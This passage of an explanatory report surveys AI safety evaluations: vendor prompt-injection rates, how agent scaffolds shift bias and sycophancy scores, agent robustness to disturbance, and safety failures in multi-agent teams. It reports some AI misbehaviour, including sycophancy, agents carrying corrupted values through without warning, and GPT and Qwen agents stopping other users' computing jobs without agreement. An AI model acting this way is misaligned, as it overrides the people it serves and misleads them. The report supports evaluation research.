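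Anthropic has since changed the arrangement again. Its early figures show that Fable 5.2, released in November, has about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 overall and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. Fable's prompt injection rate in coding could therefore change substantially between versions 5.1 and 5.2 just because Opus 4.8 answers less often.

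### Comparing companies

The July card also compares Claude with other companies' models on Gray Swan's benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time on Opus 5, 16.5% on Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts.

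Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have included some. If they did, the other models would look worse without them, so the comparison probably puts Claude at a disadvantage. It may also be a comparison of Claude models alone with whole products.

The source of the attacks also affects the results. Models targeted in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants tailor their attacks to those models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one such model, and Anthropic warned in July that Gemini's result was not directly comparable. In September, Anthropic left out all models that had been targets in the competitions. The best remaining rival was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most others scored between 24% and 53%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 was not tested on the computer-use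 scenarios, where Fable 5.1 failed most often.

Gray Swan published its own comparison in December 2026, as part of a tracker covering several kinds of risk. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest prompt injection rates, at 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, and the rates for Anthropic's models were nearly as low. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

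Comparing Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% with Fable 5.1's 1.0% from September would put Claude first, but Gray Swan's December results put Google first. Both rankings can be right, because the attacks, the Claude models and the safeguards may all have changed in between. The 0.2-point gap between the two Gemini models is probably too small to matter, but no plausible change of procedure would close the gap between 2.3% and 94.3%.

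Part of that larger gap may still come from safeguards. Nvidia and Moonshot release models that people can download and run themselves, without the filters a company may put around its own service. The high rate is the relevant one for someone who plans to run a model this way. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that such users would want a model with reasonable behaviour built in.

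Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, iAfrica reports, but it has ties to the companies it ranks. It supplies attackers for Anthropic's system cards, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-authored the competition paper. It also developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection.

OpenAI and Google have disclosed fewer figures of this kind. In February, VentureBeat singled out Anthropic as the developer that publishes prompt injection rates by product, number of attempts and safeguards. Two months earlier, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had conceded that the problem may never be fully solved. Gray Swan's tests give overall rates for GPT and Gemini models at a stated number of attempts, but no breakdown as detailed as Anthropic's, which shows rates with safeguards on and off.

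Detailed disclosure can make a company look worse. Anthropic tested its models against attackers that had practised on the test scenarios, and its cards report injection rates of 78.6% for Opus 4.6 and 90.93% for Opus 5. A competitor that published only the single-attempt rate for older attacks could report a rate close to zero for a model that is no safer.

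## The same safety questions asked through different scaffolds

A model's safety results can change even when nobody attacks it. Many products run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, calls tools or passes work between several model calls. Developers usually test for faults such as social bias without a scaffold, by sending the model a question and scoring the reply. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked the same models the same questions with and without scaffolds.

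Gringras, who came to the subject from medicine, writes in the forum post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* that the idea for the study came from a joint testing exercise. American, British and Singaporean testers gave one model the same maths test and got different results, which they traced to how they had read the answers and how long they had allowed them to be.

### The design

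Gringras preregistered the study, which means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 2 (a late addition to the plan). Each received 2,617 questions from four benchmarks:

- BBQ (800 questions) describes people from different social groups and asks about them. Half the passages don't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown", and naming a person suggests a stereotype. The other half do contain it.
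- TruthfulQA (817) asks about common misconceptions.
- The sycophancy test (500) has a user reveal their views and then ask for the model's opinion. The model passes if it doesn't pick the answer that would please the user.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 together) mix 375 harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous, with 125 harmful ones. The model should help with the former and refuse the latter.

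Another model graded the XSTest and OR-Bench answers. The other three tests are multiple-choice, and a program read off the chosen letter. "Safe" therefore means something different on each benchmark.

Every model answered every question in four ways. With direct access, the model got the question in a single call. ReAct, a widely used scaffold, let it alternate between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. The only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text, and in about three quarters of the runs the model never used them. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model reviewed the answer for bias, sycophancy and other faults, and the first copy could then revise it once.

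In the map-reduce scaffold, one call breaks the question into sub-questions. Separate "worker" calls each answer one sub-question without access to the rest. A final call combines the workers' answers, using the original question as context. Companies use this pattern for jobs too large for a single call.

This gave 62,808 answers, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded answers were Gemini's 2,000 sycophancy answers, which had come from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gringras discarded them in the October 2026 version, so the sycophancy results now cover five models. That version also revises many of the figures published in March.

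### The average effects

The share of safe answers was 75.9% with direct access, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The table gives the change from direct access in percentage points. The rows for single benchmarks use only questions that a model answered both with direct access and through the scaffold.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
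| TruthfulQA | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |
| All questions | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Failing to find a difference between two conditions doesn't show that they are equivalent, since the test may have been too small. Gringras therefore set a margin of 2 points either way in advance, and accepted equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval fell inside it. ReAct (−1.19 to −0.30) and the critic (−1.37 to −0.28) both passed. Both intervals exclude zero, so each scaffold probably has a real effect that is too small to matter on average.

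For the critic, however, the small average comes from larger effects that cancel out. The critic lowered the score on BBQ by 7.55 points and raised it on TruthfulQA by 4.13. Of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct access on a single benchmark, only four met the 2-point standard.

With the critic, accuracy on BBQ rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on passages that leave the answer open, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that contain it. This loss is also not a rise in prejudice. A model under review for bias probably answers "unknown" even when the passage gives the answer. In a follow-up experiment with 300 BBQ questions, strongly worded instructions to check for bias raised the share of "unknown" answers on passages that contain the answer from 9.4% to 31.6%. Overall accuracy fell on all six models, from a drop of 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral. A chain with the same number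 of calls but milder wording changed accuracy by less than 4 points, which suggests that the instructions mattered more than the extra steps.

Map-reduce had a much larger average effect, equivalent to one extra unsafe answer in every 14. It did worse than direct access in all 18 versions of the main analysis, which varied the models, the benchmarks and the treatment of unreadable answers. But the size of the loss depends heavily on TruthfulQA, which Gringras had expected no scaffold to affect. Without that benchmark, the average loss implied by the table is only about 2 points.

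### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Map-reduce seems to have had almost no effect on sycophancy. The average hides two large changes in opposite directions. These are the shares of questions on which each model resisted the user's view:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
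| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama gained 18.8 on the same 500 questions. With that many questions, the margin of error on each change is about 6 points at most, so neither change is likely to be due to chance. Opus's lead over Llama shrank from 38 points with direct access to 2.4 with map-reduce. Opus also fell from first place to third, behind GPT-5.2 and (by a negligible margin) Mistral.

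Llama's gain may not mean that it became more independent. On a question with two options, a model that answered at random would resist the user half the time, so a scaffold that only garbled the questions could raise Llama's score of 11.0%. But garbling can't explain the result for Opus, because it would leave Opus's score of 49.0% roughly unchanged.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions that the models wrote. On about half the items, Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, and Opus then resisted the user only 18.7% of the time. On the other items it resisted 46.0% of the time, close to its rate with direct access. Llama's sub-questions mentioned such details on about a quarter of the items. Perhaps breaking the task up more thoroughly led Opus to keep repeating cues about what the user wanted to hear. But the analysis was exploratory, and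 Opus may have been more likely to agree with the user anyway on the items that prompted such sub-questions.

Map-reduce also affected the models very differently across all the benchmarks. Opus lost 15.5 points and DeepSeek 15.1, while Llama gained 0.9 and Gemini (tested on three benchmarks) gained 0.8. Among the five models with complete results, Llama rose from last place to second. It trailed DeepSeek by 3.2 points with direct access but led by 12.8 with map-reduce.

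### How the answer options went missing

Map-reduce did the most damage on BBQ and TruthfulQA, which are both multiple-choice. To find out why, Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original inputs contained answer options, but the call that split the question almost always dropped them. The options appeared in 0 of 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

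On BBQ, this means a worker may have to decide which of two people did something without being given "unknown" as an option. The final call includes all the options, but also the workers' conclusions. On passages that leave the answer open, DeepSeek's rate of biased choices rose from 2.7% to 28.9%.

Gringras then gave the options back to the workers, with a note to take them into account, and reran 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions on five models. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe.

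| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Altogether, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. Missing options are therefore a plausible cause of much of the loss, though the note to the workers may also have helped recover answers. The shares for individual models are imprecise, and GPT-5.2's could be anywhere from 4% to 67%.

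Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause. When Gringras asked models to reason step by step with the question intact, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +5.5 points. On the same 200 questions, map-reduce lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 30.0 points.

A company could fix most of this fault by passing the options along, so the 7.3 points don't measure how much map-reduce weakens a model's safety training. The fault also has no direct equivalent in a product whose users never supply a list of answers. But the rerun did not include the sycophancy questions, so the missing options may be unrelated to the opposite changes in Opus and Llama.

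### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

If removing the options changes the results so much, question format should matter even without a scaffold. Gringras tested five models on 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Two tests of knowledge served as controls: ten questions about how AI models work, and 50 from MMLU, a broad academic test. The figures are the shares of safe or correct answers, with differences calculated before rounding.

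| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The models looked 5 to 20 points safer on the open-ended versions. The gap on sycophancy may be large because a multiple-choice question lists the agreeable answer as an option. The gap also varied between models, from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Opus. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus on multiple-choice questions (57.1% to 42.1%) but lower on open-ended ones (60.0% to 75.0%).

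That reversal is less certain than it looks because it rests on 70 questions. On the 500 multiple-choice sycophancy questions in the main study, Opus was ahead of GPT-5.2. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a separate study of three smaller models, found a similar reversal. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three when choosing from a list and the least biased when answering freely.

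Grading may also explain part of the gaps. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a model marked the open-ended ones, so a lenient model would make open-ended answers look safer. The fall on MMLU shows that the grader wasn't lenient about everything, but it followed different instructions for each test. The ten questions about AI are too few to help, since the difference on them could be anywhere from −16 to +15 points. Revision has also reduced the gap on BBQ, from 16.2 points in Gringras's forum post to 4.8 now.

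In a second condition of this experiment, three calls each saw the whole question and a fourth combined their answers. This produced 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 on the multiple-choice questions, the same as direct access, and 837 on the open-ended questions, compared with 843 for direct access. Extra calls did little harm overall when each got the full question.

### A tested model that helped build the test

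Gringras built most of the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so the prompts or the rules for reading answers might suit Opus in ways that nobody noticed. Leaving Opus out reduces the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant. The remaining models still differ strongly in how they respond to scaffolds.

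Removing Opus keeps any bias in its favour out of the averages but doesn't show whether its own results are right. Gringras argues that such a bias should have helped Opus under every scaffold, but it lost more than any other model under map-reduce. This is only partly reassuring, because if the software inflated Opus's score mainly with direct access, the starting score would be too high and the loss would look larger than it was. The sycophancy questions came from an earlier Claude model, which adds another possible advantage or disadvantage. Gringras acknowledges that the study would have to be repeated with software built by a different model.

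Some of Opus's loss also comes from answers that the software couldn't read, which count as unsafe. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of its multiple-choice answers were unreadable. Excluding unreadable answers reduces its loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7, and they may also account for part of its 16.8-point loss on sycophancy. A configuration error may have contributed to the unreadable answers. The plan allowed scaffolded answers to be twice as long as direct ones, but the shorter limit was applied to both.

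Gringras wrote simple versions of the scaffolds for the study. In a small test on DeepSeek with 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered the score by 28 points, while a map-reduce chain in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such products, lowered it by 4 points when its workers could see the original question. The 7.3-point drop therefore applies to one implementation and can't be used to predict how much another product that splits tasks would lose.

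### What half a per cent of the variance means

Another result from the same study seems to suggest that scaffolds hardly matter. Gringras calculated how much of the variance in the answers, coded as 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, each part of the design explains:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model-by-benchmark interaction | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold-by-benchmark interaction | 1.5% |
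| Model-by-scaffold interaction | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |

Most of the remainder is variation between individual answers from the same model on the same benchmark and scaffold.

The scaffold's 0.5% share of the variance is larger than it sounds, because yes-or-no outcomes vary so much from one question to the next. The four average safety rates, from 68.6% to 75.9%, have a variance of about 0.0009. If 73.65% of all answers are safe, the variance of a single answer is $0.7365\times0.2635\approx0.194$. Dividing the first variance by the second gives about 0.4%, close to the published figure. If map-reduce had lowered the safety rate by 20 points instead of 7.3, the share would still be only about 3.4%. The model explains just 1.5% by the same measure, and few people would conclude that the choice of model hardly matters.

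The 0.5% also covers only a scaffold's average effect over all models and benchmarks, so it leaves out effects that cancel out in that average. The scaffold-by-benchmark interaction is about three times as large. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds. The small share does show that a scaffold's name, without the model and the task, is a poor guide to how safe the answers will be.

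### The generalizability coefficient

The model-by-benchmark interaction causes trouble for anyone who wants to average the four benchmarks into a composite score. A model that does well on these four might do badly on four others. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for tests of people, offers a way to estimate how well a ranking would hold up. In its simplest form, the generalizability coefficient is

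$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m}+\sigma^2_{mb}/n_b}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance that models' averages would have over all benchmarks of this kind, and $n_b$ is the number of benchmarks. The model-by-benchmark variance, $\sigma^2_{mb}$, measures how far a model's relative standing on a single benchmark tends to differ from its overall standing. Benchmark difficulty doesn't appear because a test that lowers every score equally doesn't change the ranking. *AI Cartography* (2026) likewise counts only interactions with the benchmark and leftover noise as error when the aim is to rank models by their average.

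Suppose that $\sigma^2_m$ is 1 and $\sigma^2_{mb}$ is 12. The models' true averages then typically differ from one another's mean by about 1 point, but on any one benchmark a model strays from its own average by about 3.5 points. Averaging over four benchmarks reduces the variance of this error from 12 to 3, so

$$G=\frac{1}{1+12/4}=0.25.$$

A coefficient of 1 would mean that the composite ranks models perfectly, and 0 would mean that it gives no information about their true order. Under standard assumptions, $G$ is the squared correlation between the observed scores and the true averages, as Hardy, Azam and colleagues explain in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). A value of 0.25 therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. With the same variances, 12 benchmarks would give a coefficient of 0.5, and 48 would give 0.8. Adding questions to the four existing benchmarks would not help, because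 $\sigma^2_{mb}$ would stay the same.

Gringras used a fuller version that also treats the scaffolds as a sample, and got 0.251. The numbers in the example are close to the study's proportions. For 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, Gringras projects 0.51.

The 95% confidence interval, however, runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the composite could be almost anything from worthless to very good. The interval is this wide mainly because only five models had complete results. The estimate also depends heavily on which benchmarks are included, and rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy test. A different method, which can include Gemini despite its missing results, gives 0.37. The intervals for both of these estimates also include zero.

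In March, Gringras reported a coefficient of 0.000, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.752, and concluded that a composite safety score would be "statistically incoherent". That went too far, since the upper end of the interval was compatible with a fairly reliable score. In the October version, Gringras concludes instead that the question can't be settled from the data. There is still good reason not to base a decision on such a composite, because nobody has shown that it ranks these models reliably.

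### Ranking models and ranking products

Scaffolds also affect the reliability of rankings on tests of ability. Hardy and colleagues analysed nine benchmarks for AI agents, covering tasks such as programming and using websites. For each benchmark, they calculated the coefficient for ranking models, which ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, which ranged from 0.935 to 0.994.

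The same scores give such different results because the two rankings answer different questions. If a model does unusually well with one scaffold, that is useful information to someone buying the combination. To someone who wants to know how good the model is in general, it is error. For ranking models on one benchmark, Hardy and colleagues use

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_{mt}/n_t+\sigma^2_{ms}/n_s+\sigma^2_e/(n_tn_s)},$$

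where $n_t$ is the number of tasks, $n_s$ is the number of scaffolds and $\sigma^2_e$ is the remaining noise. The terms $\sigma^2_{mt}$ and $\sigma^2_{ms}$ are the model-by-task and model-by-scaffold variances. As the number of tasks grows, the terms divided by $n_t$ vanish, but $\sigma^2_{ms}/n_s$ stays. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the coefficient only from 0.148 to 0.153. On none of the nine benchmarks would it add more than about 0.1.

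Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would help much more when ranking models across different kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues project that it would raise the coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds and none had more than three.

For a company that has already chosen its scaffold, the relevant score is the one for the model and scaffold together. On Gringras's sycophancy questions, a company planning to use that version of map-reduce would compare Opus's 32.2% with GPT-5.2's 45.8%, and could ignore Opus's 49.0% with direct access.

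## Agents with equal scores, under disturbance and in teams

After a company has chosen a model and a scaffold, its agent still has to deal with customers who leave out details, policy documents that go out of date and software that changes without notice. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary faults like these reduced the performance of ten models when nobody was attacking the agent.

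### Twelve kinds of disturbance

Xu and colleagues took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon has long jobs that involve several software applications. They made 12 versions of each task, each with a different kind of disturbance. A disturbance affects one of four things the agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work, or the descriptions of its tools. It removes something the agent needs, adds something irrelevant, or replaces something true with something false.

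Each model therefore had 25 clean runs and 300 disturbed ones per benchmark, all with the same scaffold. The disturbed versions keep the original goal and leave the agent a way to reach it. For example, if a disturbance removes information, a simulated user supplies it when the agent asks. A clean run and its disturbed version differ only in the disturbance and in chance, whereas Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests also used different requests.

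To compare models, Xu and colleagues use relative degradation, the percentage of its clean score that a model loses:

$$100\,\frac{C-P}{C},$$

where $C$ is the clean score and $P$ is the disturbed one. These are the results for six of the ten models:

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, disturbed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, disturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
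| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |

Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max have the same clean score on APEX-Agents, but Qwen lost almost three times as much under disturbance. Their disturbed scores, from 300 runs each, are nearly 18 points apart. The tie in clean scores is less certain, because each clean score comes from 25 single runs and could be off by as much as 19 points, so Qwen may just have been lucky in those runs.

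On Toolathlon, Hunyuan had a larger relative loss than Qwen, but this reversal depends on a single task. Hunyuan's clean score of 16.0 means it completed four of 25 tasks. If it had completed three, its relative loss would have been about 31%, well below Qwen's.

The two GLM models are better evidence that the order depends on the benchmark, because the order of their disturbed scores also reverses. GLM-5.2 led the older GLM-5.1 by 19 points on disturbed APEX-Agents tasks and trailed it by almost 12 on disturbed Toolathlon tasks. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the relative losses on the two benchmarks is about 0.05. Random variation in the clean scores probably lowers that figure, but a buyer couldn't use one benchmark to predict results on the other.

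### When the model that loses more is still ahead

Ranking models by relative degradation can favour the weaker one. Suppose model V scores 90 on clean tasks and 54 on disturbed ones, while model W scores 50 and 45. V loses 40% and W loses 10%, but V still scores higher on the disturbed tasks. The same thing happened on APEX-Agents, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest relative loss of the ten models and Kimi-K3 had the smallest, but DeepSeek still finished eight points ahead of Kimi.

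A company that knows its documents are messy should compare the disturbed scores directly. Relative degradation is more useful to someone who has tested a model on clean tasks and wants to know how far to discount the result. Which benchmark looks harder hit also depends on the measure. The average model lost more points on APEX-Agents than on Toolathlon (15.3 against 6.6), but a smaller share of its clean score (21.8% against 26.4%).

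A single score under disturbance also depends on the mix of disturbances in the test. Xu and colleagues broke down the results for five models. On APEX-Agents, changes to the written procedures lowered scores the most, and irrelevant additions hurt more than omissions or errors. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was especially harmful, so a test with more such omissions would lower scores there without any change in the models.

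Agents that failed under disturbance rarely warned of a possible error. Xu and colleagues read the full record of 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the clean task and failed on the disturbed one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. The most common error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the final output.

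One weakness in the design is that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the ten models, also chose which part of each task to disturb. It lost only 4.4% on APEX-Agents, and this role may have helped it.

### Broken tools and reworded requests

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured robustness with almost the same ratio. They tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and other tools, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. For each disturbance they calculated

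$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy when disturbed}}{\text{clean accuracy}},\,1\right),$$

so a relative loss of 30% gives $R=0.70$. The cap means that a model which happens to do better when disturbed scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues used three disturbances: tool faults such as timeouts, changes of data format such as renamed fields, and rewordings of the instructions with typos and abbreviations. A model's robustness score is the plain average of the three ratios.

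Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, averages results over both benchmarks. Twelve of the 15 models score at least 0.95 for tool faults, and eight of those score 1.00. Rewording scores range from 0.76 to 0.96. Tool-fault scores therefore do little to separate most of the models, yet they make up a third of the robustness score. The full 0.20 gap in rewording changes the robustness score by less than 0.07.

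The high scores for tool faults may partly reflect a mild test. The test software makes a fifth of tool calls fail at first. According to the published pseudocode, it then retries each failed call up to three times. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so the agent sees an error on only about 2% of its calls.

Averaging can also make agents with different weaknesses look alike. On Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* leaderboard, two neighbouring agents have robustness scores of 0.88 and 0.87. One scores 1.00 for tool faults and 0.70 for rewording, while the other scores 0.81 and 0.84. The first is the better choice for a company with unreliable software, but not for one whose customers write carelessly. Both agents answered fewer than a third of the clean questions correctly, so the ratios are rough.

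Rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions, which limits the harm from a misreading. An agent searching the web, by their explanation, may take a completely different course of action. They also keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

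### One agent or a team of nine

All of these tests used agents working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job either to one agent or to a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the job into eight parts, and each coder did one.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program catches, so it shows which requirement an agent favored. The other job was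 a news recommender that had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

The table shows the difference in percentage points between the team's average safety score and the single agent's. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59.5 | −3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | −35.7 | −16.6 |
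| Opus 4.6 | −34.8 | −12.0 |
| Opus 4.1 | −4.7 | −14.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −0.9 | −13.8 |

Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents on the recommender task and the largest on the other. A developer who tested it only on the recommender would have concluded that teams were nearly as safe as single agents.

In the sepsis task, at least one member of the nine-agent teams noticed that the program was missing sick patients in only 27% of runs on average, and Mythos Preview teams noticed it less often than the single agent did. If each team member had checked as readily as an agent working alone, the attempt formula would predict that teams found more problems, because nine agents have more chances than one to notice them. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams mostly kept to their own part of the work, so often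 nobody tested the whole program. Those who did see a problem were also less likely to fix it.

To test this explanation, they had a model read the records and note whether anyone had tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the average sepsis gap from 24.1 points to 3.9. The recommender gap shrank only from 12.4 to 10.4, so most of it has some other cause. Even the sepsis result isn't proof, because the experiment did not assign these behaviours at random.

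Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the team worked. These are the average gains in safety score over the original team, in points:

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Specification and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | +24.1 | +12.4 |

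The safety lead could change any part of the program, no matter who had written it. Combining the lead with a written specification was the most reliable remedy, though it closed only about two thirds of the gap on the recommender. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

The gaps in these two tasks are probably larger than usual, because Srinivasan and colleagues chose tasks on which an earlier study had found teams to be less safe. They also tested the models on ten consulting assignments, where Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap and most of the others showed smaller ones. All five models were versions of Claude.

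### One agent for each user

The nine agents in that study shared a goal, but in practice, agents that meet may be working for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a release deadline, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and groups sharing an order or a booking.

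Teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting, even when the agents could message each other. With Opus 5, the team achieved 30% of the best possible value from the computing budget, and the coordinator achieved 64%. The gap was smaller for the release deadline, where the team achieved 81% and the coordinator 92%. In the shared orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the team did.

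The clinic's calendar was full, so an agent had to move a routine appointment to make room for an urgent patient, then rebook the displaced patient. The table gives the percentage of urgent cases in which both steps succeeded. The agent received the facts about a patient either in one call or over several.

| Model | Coordinator, one call | Team, one call | Coordinator, several calls | Team, several calls |
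|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |

When the facts came over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best coordinator, but its teams ranked third, behind those of Opus 5 and Qwen. When the facts came in one call, Sol's teams were the best of the five and Opus's were the worst. Scattering the facts barely affected the Opus teams. Their main weakness was that they often booked an urgent patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

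Team size also matters. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

A group can also score well while its agents behave badly. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A Claude model decided what counted as agreement, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

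Each setting needed its own remedy. In the computing-budget setting, adding an agent told to rank jobs by value let teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator, but not teams of 16. In the clinic setting, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' score across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. A coordinator without those instructions scored 84.3%.

Paliskara and colleagues reran cases of shared orders and bookings in which the team had ignored the user's request. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 45.5% of unchanged reruns and in 47.4% of reruns where only a lead agent could complete the order. Blocking completion until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%. Without the unchanged reruns as a control, restricting completion to a lead agent would have seemed to fix almost half of the failures.

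### From individual rates to group results

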